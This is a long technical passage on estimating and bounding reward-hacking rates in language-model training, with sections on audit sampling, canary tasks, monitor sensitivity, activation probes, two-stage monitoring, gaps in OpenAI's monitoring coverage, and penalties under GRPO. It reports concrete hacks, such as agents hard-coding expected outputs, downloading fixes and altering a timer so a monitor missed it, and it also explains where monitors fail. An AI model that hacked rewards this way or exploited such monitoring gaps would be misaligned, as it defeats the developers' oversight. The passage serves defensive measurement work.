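Pinterest uses this kind of sampling every day to estimate how many views go to posts that break its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The chance of selecting a post depends on its views and on a risk score from the company's safety models. Pinterest adds a small constant to the score so that every post can be selected, and gives posts without a score a typical one. The score affects only selection, and a language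 model then judges whether each selected post breaks a rule. In production, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone.

Dobi and colleagues also tested how strongly sampling should favor posts with high risk scores, using a simulated collection of 300,000 posts of which 0.5% broke the rules. They drew 10,000 posts, weighting each post's chance of selection by its score raised to a power γ. Increasing γ from 0, which ignores the score, to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and increasing it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. The sample was mostly high-risk posts, and the few low-risk ones had such large weights that the effective sample size fell to about 100 posts, or 1% of the actual size.

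If every audit takes the same effort, auditors can estimate the overall hack rate most precisely by making the fraction audited in each environment proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is that environment's expected hack rate. An environment with an expected hack rate of 10% should then get about ten times the auditing fraction of one at 0.1%, even though its expected rate is a hundred times higher.

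A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made their simulated score much less accurate, the interval widened by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. A monitor that gets worse during training wouldn't bias the estimate either, provided that the software records each rollout's selection probability when it draws the rollout and the audits remain accurate.

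### The Avalon-M1 audit rounds

In each regular audit round, the Avalon-M1 team checked all 10,000 to 100,000 sessions and examined a few closely. The team used software to extract every session's tool results, rewards, errors and reason for ending, then ran several checks.

| Check | What the team looked for | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants | Several final results in one session, results accepted after the end, infinite or undefined rewards | All sessions in the round |
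| Health rates | Sessions lost to crashes | All sessions in the round |
| Signatures | Reads of grader files, downloads from code-hosting sites, attempts to reach later versions of the code | All sessions in the round |
| Repeated scores | Many sessions with exactly the same score | All sessions in the round |
| Reconstruction | What the submitted work really does | The three best-scoring sessions in each environment |

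The team confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. During the run, it merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories, though many were for crashes or incorrect grading unrelated to hacking.

Choosing the top three in every environment gives small environments as much attention as large ones. It also catches hacks that earn exceptional scores. In an environment where the task was to write a C compiler, one agent stored the expected outputs in a table and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. But the WebAssembly programs that always printed "error" scored only 75% of the best honest result, so choosing the top three could easily have missed them. They were found because many of them had exactly the same score.

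These checks are unlikely to find an unfamiliar hack with an ordinary, varying score, because the team reconstructed no randomly chosen sessions. Adding three random sessions per environment would double the number of reconstructions from 441 to 882 per round. After ten rounds, each environment would have 30 random audits. If all 30 were clean, the team could rule out an average hack rate of 10% in that environment.

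That count should restart after a repair. After the team removed later code versions from one environment, 24 of 66 sessions in a follow-up audit downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the others. At that hack rate, auditing seven random sessions would have had a better than 95% chance of revealing the new route.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a training run in which more of the checking happened before the update. A model-based judge examined every submission that passed the tests, and submissions it classified as successful hacks received no reward. This covers all the passing rollouts, but the judge can make mistakes. Avalon-M1's reconstructions provide stronger evidence but cover far fewer sessions.

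### Canary problems

A developer can plant tasks that are deliberately easy to hack and watch what the model does, instead of searching for hacks in ordinary tasks. These planted tasks are called canaries, after canary tokens in computer security, which are credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes test cases whose reference answers no honest analysis could produce, so a perfect score on the test suite triggers an audit. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes hiding random values in parts of the environment that an honest solver has no reason to read. If one of these values appears in the model's output, the model has accessed something it shouldn't have.

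*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) develops a more general version. The designer wraps an existing environment in software that adds known loopholes, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and records every action the model takes. Opening the file counts as a hack, so no person or language model has to judge the transcript. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) takes a similar approach to a benchmark of command-line tasks.

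Canaries could make a rare behaviour easier to detect by eliciting it more often. If a model hacks on 0.1% of ordinary rollouts but on 10% of canaries, the developer needs 29 canary attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a hack, compared with 2,995 ordinary audits. The hack rate on canaries can't be used to estimate the rate in the run, even with reweighting, because canaries aren't a sample of the run's tasks. The developer should keep canaries out of the training update, or at least withhold the reward, because training on rewarded hacks would teach the model to hack.

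*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) advises treating a passed canary as a warning, not proof of cheating, because a coincidence, an ambiguous problem or an unrelated bug can also cause a pass. A model that exploits only some loopholes may also leave the canaries alone. The paper recommends measuring how many real exploits canaries detect and how often they raise false alarms.

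Little evidence of that kind has been published. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. It lists the effectiveness of canaries among the questions for that environment but reports no result on it. EvilGenie's ambiguous problems provide some indirect support, since models hacked more when honest work couldn't succeed.

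A related experiment by EleutherAI suggests that canaries may work better for some models than others. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others, since a canary might likewise contain a different loophole from the one a model learned to use in training. When the prompt asked for hacks, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-32B both used about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20b still used about 25%, but Qwen3-32B used fewer than 5%. At those rates, a developer would need 11 canary attempts to have a 95% chance of catching GPT-OSS-20b, and at least 59 for Qwen3-32B.

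## Monitors that miss hacks and rollouts that no monitor sees

A sample in which a monitor finds no hacks is weaker evidence than a sample known to contain none, because the monitor may have missed some. A larger sample can make up for a monitor that misses some hacks, but not for a kind of hack that the monitor never detects, or for rollouts that never reach the monitor.

### Sample sizes for an imperfect monitor

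A rollout drawn at random is a hack with probability p, and the monitor flags a hack with probability s, so each draw turns up a hack with probability s × p. Assume for now that someone audits every flag, so that false alarms cost time but cause no errors. The chance that n draws turn up nothing is

(1 − s × p)^n

and keeping that chance at or below α takes

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − s × p)

With s at 0.8, p at 1% and α at 5%, the division is −2.9957 / −0.00803 = 372.97, so the developer needs 373 rollouts instead of 299.

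| Sensitivity of the monitor | Rollouts needed to exclude a 1% hack rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 95% | 314 |
| 80% | 373 |
| 60% | 498 |
| 20% | 1,497 |
| 0% | no number is enough |

The 95% and 60% rows match the two monitors that Baker and colleagues compared, one with access to the model's reasoning and one without. At low hack rates, the rule of three becomes 3/(s × n).

A clean sample limits only the product s × p, the monitor's sensitivity times the hack rate. The 373 clean rollouts rule out a product of 0.8%, which could be a 1% hack rate with 80% sensitivity or a 2% hack rate with 40% sensitivity. To put a limit on the hack rate itself, the developer needs a separate estimate of s.

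Veterinary services have the same problem when they want to show that a country is free of a disease. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* sets out a plan for a viral infection of cattle, which assumes a blood test with 80% sensitivity and aims for 95% confidence of detecting infection in 3.5% of herds. The formula gives 106 herds, as in the plan. Choosing 80% took some judgement, because the test's sensitivity was 83% in experiments, 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria, and 75–80% in later field trials elsewhere. If 59% had been right, 106 negative herds would have ruled out only infection rates above about 4.7%. A developer who tests a monitor on a collection of known hacks gets something like the experimental estimate of sensitivity.

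A monitor's average sensitivity can also hide a kind of hack that it never catches. Suppose a monitor catches every hack of four kinds and none of a fifth. Its sensitivity is 80% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but the 373 clean rollouts rule out a 1% hack rate only if the hacks in the run have the same mix. If the model has discovered only the fifth kind, it could hack on every rollout and the sample would still look clean. To bound the rate of that kind of hack, the developer needs audits or a monitor that works differently.

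Running the same monitor twice catches more hacks if its misses are random. A monitor with 80% sensitivity would then reach 96%, since 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. But if it misses a hack because it doesn't recognise the trick, the second reading will probably miss it too. Developers can find out which is happening by rerunning the monitor on known hacks that it missed the first time.

*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that absolute proof of freedom would require testing every individual with a perfect test. The same is true of a training run. If a monitor with 80% sensitivity reads every rollout and finds nothing, there is still a 20% chance that it would have missed a single hack. Two hacks would both escape with a probability of 4%, if the misses are independent, so the developer can exclude two or more hacks but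 not one. When the monitor reads only a fraction f of the run, the chance of catching at least one of K hacks is about

1 − (1 − f × s)^K

If the run contains the 46 hacks expected at Qwen3-4B's starting rate, this monitor must read 7.9% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. A monitor that caught every hack it read would need to read 6.3%.

### How METR measured its monitors

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built a dataset called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) because it had no reliable way to check its own monitors. The dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working as agents on software and research tasks. Among them are 103 cases in which a model hacked or tried to hack without being told to. METR found these cases through anomalous scores, keyword searches and automated classification, and a person reviewed each one. Reviewers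 also confirmed that 1,014 transcripts were benign.

Each monitor was a language model with a simple prompt. METR split every transcript into chunks, included the transcript's first five messages in each chunk to show the monitor the task, and asked for a score from 0 to 10. The best monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen hack had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen innocent transcript, with ties counting as half. METR also set a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, which produced about as many false alarms as its researchers could review during an evaluation. At that threshold, the most sensitive monitor caught 87% of hacks.

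With only 103 hacks, the 95% confidence interval for that sensitivity runs from roughly 79% to 93%, assuming the hacks are independent. This uncertainty has little effect on the sample size needed, since ruling out a 1% hack rate would take 378 rollouts at 79% sensitivity and 321 at 93%.

How METR found the hacks matters more, because the dataset leaves out any hack that produced no odd score, contained no telltale word and escaped the classifiers. If, hypothetically, METR had overlooked 50 such hacks and the monitor would have missed them all, the monitor's real sensitivity would be about 59%. METR did notice monitors failing to flag a few obvious hacks that it had found in other ways. In one, an agent whose task was to speed up a program altered the clock so that the scorer measured a thousandth of the real running time. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the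 agent had not tampered with any timers.

The dataset also includes 8,229 transcripts that METR presumed innocent without a full review. METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, which is nearly 500 transcripts, though not all of those would contain reward hacking. METR therefore used only reviewed transcripts to measure the monitors.

METR found that hiding the agent's reasoning from monitors made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking, whereas Baker and colleagues found a large difference. METR had few hacks with visible reasoning, so its evidence is weak. It suspects that an attempted hack usually shows up in the code anyway. If so, the reasoning would matter most for hacks whose code looks ordinary.

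All of these transcripts come from finished models on evaluation tasks. A model in training may produce different hacks, and training can lower a monitor's sensitivity.

### Activation probes

A language model that judges rollouts has to read them, which is slow when agents work for hours. A probe instead uses activations, the internal numbers that the monitored model computes as it works. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a search for a pattern in these numbers that accompanies hacking.

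They used a method called difference in means. The researcher runs the model on examples of hacking and of honest work, records the activations as lists of numbers (vectors), and subtracts one average from the other:

direction = average activation on hacks − average activation on honest work

The simplest kind of probe scores a new rollout by taking the dot product of its activations with this direction. A high score means that the activations resemble those from the hacking examples, and the probe flags rollouts that score above a threshold.

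Goodfire's examples were simple pieces of synthetic code. To find out what the direction represented, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a system that converted aerial photographs to maps and cheated by hiding information it would need later. The direction therefore seems to represent something broader than faulty test code, which would make it useful for catching hacks that nobody has described yet.

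Goodfire reports that its probes caught hacks missed by language-model monitors that read the model's reasoning, and that the probes worked well outside their training data. It considers a second language model too expensive to use as a judge at scale. But probes also required extra GPU time in *Steering RL Training*.

The same research found reward hacking in 50–96% of rollouts across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks. Those rates aren't comparable with Qwen3-4B's 0.09%, because Goodfire's examples of hacking include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, and a model might do either and still solve the task honestly. Hacks are also easier to find when they make up half the rollouts, because even a mediocre monitor's flags will then mostly be right.

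A probe and a language-model judge can complement each other if they miss different hacks. If the judge catches 87% of hacks, the probe catches 80%, and their misses are independent, together they catch 97%. Using both also produces more false alarms. If each flags 5% of innocent rollouts, together they flag almost 10%.

The overlap between the judge and the probe also gives a rough estimate of how many hacks both missed. Suppose audits confirm 90 hacks that the judge flagged and 80 that the probe flagged, with 72 on both lists. The judge caught 72 of the probe's 80, or 90%. If it caught 90% of all hacks, there were 100 in total. The two monitors found 98 of them, so both missed two. Ecologists use this calculation, known as capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if the same hacks are hard for both monitors to detect, and it can't include a kind of hack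 that neither ever flags.

### When false alarms outnumber hacks

Let b be the false-alarm rate, the probability that the monitor flags an innocent rollout. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for the share of flags that are correct, which epidemiologists call the positive predictive value:

share of flags that are hacks = s × p / [s × p + b × (1 − p)]

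The table applies it to a LeetCode run of 51,200 rollouts, using METR's figures of 87% for s and 5% for b.

| Hack rate | Hacks flagged | Innocent rollouts flagged | Share of flags that are hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 40 | 2,558 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 445 | 2,534 | 15% |
| 10% | 4,454 | 2,304 | 66% |
| 50% | 22,272 | 1,280 | 95% |

In the first row, an auditor who spends five minutes on each flag would need more than 200 hours to confirm 40 hacks. For half of the flags to be hacks at the same hack rate, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one in 1,200 innocent rollouts. Confirming such a low false-alarm rate would take several thousand innocent examples, more than METR reviewed. METR says that its monitors are useful where people can review some false alarms, but need much improvement where people can review only very few.

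False alarms become unmanageable at large scale. Goodfire notes that one Anthropic investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. On that many transcripts, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 24 million false alarms.

A developer who wants only the overall hack rate might hope to skip the audits and correct the share of flagged rollouts, w, for the monitor's known error rates. Flags come from hacks and from innocent rollouts, so

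w = s × p + b × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (w − b) / (s − b)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works and where it fails. If the monitor flags hacks and innocent rollouts at the same rate, the denominator is zero and the flags carry no information about the hack rate. If the monitor flags a smaller share of rollouts than its assumed false-alarm rate, the estimate is negative, and at least one of the numbers must be wrong or affected by chance.

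With METR's rates, a monitor that flags 5.5% of rollouts implies a hack rate of

(0.055 − 0.05) / (0.87 − 0.05) = 0.6%

But the same flags imply a hack rate of 1.8% if the real false-alarm rate is 4%, and no hacks if it is 5.5%. Small errors in the false-alarm rate change the estimate so much because nearly all the flags are false alarms.

Edwards and colleagues also give the variance of the estimate. For n monitored rollouts, with s measured on m known hacks and b on r known innocent rollouts, it is

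[w(1 − w)/n + s(1 − s)p²/m + b(1 − b)(1 − p)²/r] / (s − b)²

Suppose the developer monitors all 51,200 rollouts and has measured the error rates on as many examples as METR had, 103 hacks and 1,014 innocent transcripts. The estimate of 0.6% then has a standard error of 0.84 percentage points, and about 98% of the variance comes from the innocent examples, so monitoring more rollouts would hardly help. The developer would need about 29,000 checked innocent examples to reduce the standard error to 0.2 points.

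Medical studies have the same problem. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty arose because the validation study measured the false-alarm rate on only 32 women without HIV. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's confidence interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

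This correction can be useful once hacking is common. When a hack is rare, auditing the flags is much safer because b then no longer matters. Polio surveillance works this way. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* treats false positives as impossible because health workers follow up every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out.

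### Auditing the flags and a random share of the rest

Two-stage monitoring combines a monitor that is cheap enough to read everything with a stronger check that isn't:

1. The cheap monitor reads every rollout.
2. Every flagged rollout goes to the stronger check.
3. A random share of the unflagged rollouts goes to the stronger check too.

Without the third step, the developer learns how often the cheap monitor raises false alarms but nothing about how many hacks it misses.

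Suppose the cheap monitor reads a million rollouts and flags 2% of them, or 20,000. The developer sends all of these to the stronger check, along with 5% of the other 980,000, which is 49,000. If the stronger check finds no hacks among the 49,000 and never errs, the rule of three limits the number in the unflagged pool to

3 / 49,000 × 980,000 = 60

The exact limit is 58. Each hack had a 5% chance of being selected, so the probability of selecting none of 59 hacks is 0.95^59, or 4.8%.

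If the stronger check has a sensitivity of 80%, each unflagged hack has a 4% chance of discovery, and the limit rises to 73. The next table shows the limits for other random shares when the random checks find no hacks.

| Share of unflagged rollouts checked | Extra checks | Most hacks left, perfect check | Most hacks left, 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,800 | 298 | 372 |
| 5% | 49,000 | 58 | 73 |
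| 10% | 98,000 | 28 | 35 |
| 25% | 245,000 | 10 | 13 |

Finding one hack among the 49,000 would raise the upper limit on hacks in the unflagged pool from about 60 to about 95, assuming the check misses none. The best estimate would then be 20, since each hack found represents 20 in the pool.

The random checks also measure the cheap monitor's sensitivity on the run's own hacks instead of a test set. Suppose a perfect stronger check confirms 800 hacks among the flagged rollouts and finds none among the 49,000. At most 58 hacks remain among the unflagged rollouts, so the cheap monitor caught at least 800 of 858, or 93%. If the check confirms only 20 hacks, the same calculation guarantees a sensitivity of only 26%. A developer can therefore show that a monitor works well when hacks are common, but when hacks are rare, the evidence is weak even for a good monitor.

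An imperfect stronger check can also clear hacks that the weaker monitor flagged. If the stronger check catches 80% of hacks and confirms 800, the flagged rollouts probably contained about 1,000, and it wrongly cleared about 200. That is far more than the 73 that could remain in the unflagged pool. Some audits should therefore go to flagged rollouts that the stronger check has cleared. About 1% of those cleared rollouts would be hacks, so a person who audited 299 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

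Two-stage monitoring is much better than a simple random sample for finding hacks and removing their rewards, but the random sample gives a slightly tighter limit on the number of hacks when there are none to find. The two-stage plan uses 69,000 stronger checks. If the developer used them all on a random sample of the million rollouts and found no hacks, the limit for the whole run would be 41, compared with 58 under the two-stage plan. But if the run contained 1,000 hacks and the first-stage monitor flagged 800 of them, the two-stage plan would find about 810, compared with 69 for the random sample.

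### OpenAI's layered monitoring

At five minutes each, 69,000 human audits would take 5,750 hours, so in a large run the stronger check usually has to be another model, with people brought in only at the end. In OpenAI's internal system, for example, people respond only after four automated layers.

Adding layers reduces the work for people but also creates more places to lose a hack. If a case moves up only when the layer below passes it on, the sensitivities multiply. Four layers that each pass on 90% of the hacks they receive would together deliver 66% of them to the people at the end, and four at 80% would deliver 41%. (These are illustrative figures, not OpenAI's.)

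The purpose of sending a random 5% of unflagged cases up to the next layer is to estimate how many hacks a layer misses. It catches only one in twenty of those hacks, so it raises the layer's effective sensitivity from 80% to 81%.

OpenAI evaluates its system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. The audits come closest to measuring sensitivity on real cases, provided that the auditors choose some of the traffic at random. Recorded incidents leave out anything that nobody noticed, and simulated attacks are limited to behaviour that somebody thought to simulate.

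The system is also meant to detect misalignment and unauthorised actions by agents, so a detection rate for such behaviour isn't a value of s for reward hacking. An agent that opens a file it has no permission to read has done something unauthorised, even if it then solves the task properly. The WebAssembly programs in Avalon-M1 that printed "error" every time earned reward without doing the task, but a monitor that looks for unauthorised actions might not flag them. A developer who wants to bound the hack rate with a general monitor has to measure its detection rate on hacks separately.

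### Rollouts that no monitor sees

Every bound so far applies only to rollouts that the developer could have selected. Coverage is the share of the run's rollouts for which that is true. The remaining rollouts could all be hacks, so in the worst case

upper bound for the whole run = coverage × bound for the covered part + (1 − coverage)

The table gives this worst case for two sample sizes, each with perfect checks that find no hacks.

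| Coverage | Upper bound after 299 clean checks | Upper bound after 29,956 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 99.2% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 94% | 6.9% | 6.0% |
| 75% | 26% | 25% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Running a hundred times as many checks makes the bound a hundred times tighter at full coverage, but lowers it by less than one percentage point at 94% coverage.

The coverage figures in the middle three rows come from OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes work that two researchers from METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research did inside the company from July 21 to August 11, 2026. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covered. They had access to the internal codebase, interviewed about a dozen staff, and assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21.

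*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives estimates of how much agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. The share was about 75–94% for internal agents that used OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for sending requests to its models, and ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. METR described this range as substantially uncertain in both directions. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share was 99.2%.

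Monitors don't necessarily read all eligible traffic. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports METR's estimate that about 10% of eligible Codex traffic went unmonitored from May to July because of a gap in the system. OpenAI's staff had already spotted the gap, and they fixed it during the exercise. Together, the two figures suggest that the monitor covered about 89% of all Codex traffic in that period.

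Those percentages describe agents at work inside the company. Constantin reports that the monitor didn't cover reinforcement learning runs at all when the exercise began, which is the case shown in the bottom row of the table. Other checks may have caught hacks in those runs, but a clean record from this monitor would have provided no evidence about whether the runs contained hacks.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. That closes the largest gap for its strongest models, though the commitment doesn't cover runs of weaker models. A developer would still need to know what share of a monitored run's rollouts each layer reads to bound the hack rate in that run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring during training and monitoring of internal deployment as separate activities.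 A developer should also report their coverage separately, because good coverage of coding agents is not evidence of good coverage of training.

The worst case is often too pessimistic, because the unmonitored rollouts may be much like the others. Edwards and colleagues used a more moderate correction in their HIV example, where 19 of the 244 women refused the test. The women who refused tended to be younger and more educated than the rest, and the correction gave more weight to tested women who resembled them. This raised the corrected estimate only from 2.4% to 2.5%. Counting every refusal as a positive would have raised the uncorrected rate from 5.3% to 12.7%.

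The weighting works only if the study tested some women of every relevant type, and if women who refused were no more likely to have HIV than similar women who took the test. A developer could apply it when scattered rollouts are missing from the logs, but not when an environment's rollouts never reach the monitor, because there are then no monitored rollouts from that environment to give extra weight to.

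Developers can measure coverage without finding any hacks, by comparing the rollouts that received a reward with those in the monitor's log. A 200-step LeetCode run with 256 rollouts per step should have 51,200 in both. If the log contains only 48,640, coverage is 95%, and the developer should check where the missing 2,560 came from. They could be timeouts scattered across the run or all the rollouts from its last ten steps, which shaped the model the developer is about to keep.

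## Penalising the hacks that random audits find

Penalising the hacks that random audits find can lower the hack rate, whereas knowing the rate alone does not. This works only if the penalties outweigh the full reward that undetected hacks still receive.

### When hacking stops paying

Let a be the reward for passing the weak verifier, b the reward for failing it, and c the reward for a hack that an audit has caught. (Here b is a reward, not a false-alarm rate.) If each hack has a probability π of being audited, a hack earns on average

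(1 − π) × a + π × c

This is less than the reward for an honest failure when

π > (a − b) / (a − c)

In the LeetCode environment, a is 3.5 and b is 0.5. If a caught hack gets 0.5, like any other failure, the threshold is 3/3, so the developer has to audit every hack. If it gets −2.5, the threshold is 3/6, or one half. If it gets −11.5, the threshold is 3/15, or one fifth.

Some honest attempts succeed, which makes hacking easier to deter. GRPO compares each rollout with its group's mean, and the hacks themselves are part of that mean. If a share k of the group are hacks, the average hack beats the mean by

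(1 − k) × (average hack reward − average honest reward)

The sign depends only on how hacks compare with honest attempts at the same prompt, so the average honest reward replaces b in the threshold. At a solve rate of 35%, that average is 1.55.

| Reward for a caught hack (c) | Share of hacks to audit if honest attempts always fail | Share to audit if 35% of honest attempts pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 65% |
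| −2.5 | 50% | 33% |
| −11.5 | 20% | 13% |

Easier problems raise the honest average further. Wong and colleagues trained models on three sets of coding problems without a monitor. On the hardest set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, it learned to hack in every run. On the easiest set, where it initially solved 49%, it learned to hack in only 60% of runs, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average.

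An average solve rate can hide the problems where hacking gains the most reward over an honest attempt. On a problem that the model never solves, an honest attempt gets a reward of 0.5, and the developer needs the higher audit share. Li and colleagues audited a random 33% of passing rollouts and gave caught hacks −2.5, which is right at the threshold for a 35% solve rate. The audits didn't work. Hacks made up 46–56% of rollouts in the last ten of 40 steps across three runs, compared with 53% in a run without audits.

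They also audited every passing rollout and gave caught hacks a reward of 0.5. Hacks still made up 21%, 1% and 8% of rollouts late in the three runs, probably because correct answers that also overwrote the tests kept their reward, which continued to reinforce overwriting. Full audits that gave caught hacks a reward of −2.5 eliminated the hacks.

### Why a heavier penalty may not help

A reward of −11.5 is four times as far below the reward for an honest failure as −2.5 is, but it often discourages hacking no more strongly, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which grows with the penalty.

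In a group with one hack and 15 honest failures, the hack's advantage is 3.75 if no audit catches it and −3.75 if one does, whether the penalised reward is −2.5 or −11.5. If π is the probability that an audit catches the hack, its average advantage is 3.75 × (1 − 2π). The developer therefore has to audit half of such hacks to bring the average down to zero, however severe the penalty.

A heavy penalty helps more when a group contains several hacks and the developer audits rollouts separately. With four hacks and 12 failures, a reward of −11.5 makes the total advantage of the hacks negative once the developer audits about 31% of them. This is lower than 50%, but higher than the 20% that the simple formula gives.

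Li and colleagues tested this penalty by auditing 40% of passing rollouts individually. Hacking stayed low in one run and rose to 13.7% in another. Auditing whole groups at the same rate failed in both runs. When an audit covers an entire group whose only passes are hacks, dividing by the standard deviation again cancels the size of the penalty, so a 40% audit rate is below the one half needed to discourage hacking.

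Some versions of GRPO leave out the division. For those versions, the simple formula correctly describes the penalty's average effect on training, but a rare, very large penalty makes individual updates erratic.

### Why the training record can't replace audits

The proof by Moya and colleagues that the record of prompts, rollouts and rewards can't reveal hacks compares two imaginary runs.

Every answer that the verifier accepts in the first run is correct, while some accepted answers in the second are hacks. Both runs start with the same model and make the same random choices, so they draw the same prompt and produce the same answer. The verifier gives that answer the same reward in both, and the algorithm makes the same update. This repeats at every step, so the two records are identical however long training lasts. An alarm based on the record therefore goes off in both runs or in neither,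 and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help. Suppose both runs contain hacks, but the accepted answers that are correct in one are the hacks in the other. Any guess about a particular accepted answer is then right in one run and wrong in the other. Any change to training that makes hacks rarer in the first run makes correct answers rarer in the second. So the KL penalty, a common safeguard that keeps a model close to its starting point, can limit how far the hack rate moves but can't guarantee that it falls while correct answers remain.

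The proof applies to methods whose only information about the task is what the verifier accepts. A judge with the extra information that a solution shouldn't contain its own test function may be able to distinguish the two runs. An audit provides this kind of information directly for each rollout it examines.

### How hacking feeds its own growth

The same paper explains why hacks can crowd out correct answers even though the verifier pays both equally. Let p be the hack rate, as before, let k now be the share of rollouts that are correct, and let q be the share of accepted rollouts that are hacks. Under a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer,

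growth rate of ln(p / k) = accepted share × rejected share × (leakage + q × gap²)

The gap measures the difference between the parameter changes that favour hacks and those that favour correct answers. Leakage is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also makes the model prefer hacks to correct answers, and negative if it does the opposite. The last term is never negative, and it grows with q. As hacks become more common among accepted answers, they contribute more to the update, which favours further hacking.

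The simplest case is a model that chooses between one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, with a separate parameter for each. The formula then reduces to

growth rate of ln(p / k) = (1 − p − k) × (p − k)

so hacks gain on correct answers exactly when they are already the more common of the two.

Moya and colleagues also simulated a somewhat more complex choice problem, small enough to calculate every probability exactly. The verifier accepted two thirds of answers at the start. When hacks made up 10% of the accepted answers, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. A penalty therefore has less hacking to counteract if it is introduced before hacks outnumber correct answers.

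### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya's group proposes using audits to change the update itself, a method they call projected audit correction. It has four steps:

1. Calculate R, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the share of accepted answers fastest. Ordinary training follows R.
2. Use the audited hacks to estimate H, the direction that raises the hack rate fastest.
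3. Remove the part of H that lies along R, leaving H′ = H − (H·R / R·R) × R.
4. Update the model along R − λH′, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

The correction doesn't slow the growth in accepted answers, because H′ is at right angles to R. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so any reduction in hacks from the correction is matched by an equal increase in correct answers.

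Suppose a model has only two parameters, with R = (1, 0) and H = (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary training raises acceptance at a rate of 1, with 0.6 from hacks and 0.4 from correct answers. Step 3 gives H′ = (0, 0.8). With λ = 1, acceptance still rises at a rate of 1, but hacks fall slightly, at a rate of 0.6 − 0.64 = −0.04, while correct answers rise at 1.04. With λ = 0.5, hacks would still rise, at 0.28. Subtracting all of H instead of H′, with λ = 1, would reduce the growth in acceptance to 0.4. In one of the paper's simulations with a neural network, this cruder correction initially made both hacks and correct answers rarer.

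The paper's control theorem puts a ceiling on the hacked share q over a stretch of training, given three assumptions:

- The probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and the model keeps some chance of producing both hacks and correct answers.
- The audits cover every hack that the model has any chance of producing.
- The correction stays strong enough. The squared length of H′, divided by the accepted share, is always at least κ × q for some fixed positive κ.

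If D is the greatest pressure towards hacking that the verifier's rewards exert during this time, then

q(t) ≤ q(0) × e^(−λκt) + D / (4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

Only the first term shrinks with time. With D = 1 and λκ = 5, the ceiling settles at 5%, so the theorem doesn't rule out hacking that persists at that level. The theorem assumes accurate audits, a verifier that never changes, and exact gradients followed in infinitely small steps.

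In practice, each training update uses a sampled batch and a finite step. To estimate H from partial audits, the developer weights each audited hack by one over its chance of being audited, as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, but the update from a single batch can still go in the wrong direction.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying it was a hack. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with and without the correction, using five random seeds.

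| Training method | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| With correction, every accepted answer audited | 97.2% |
| With correction, a random quarter audited | 95.2% |

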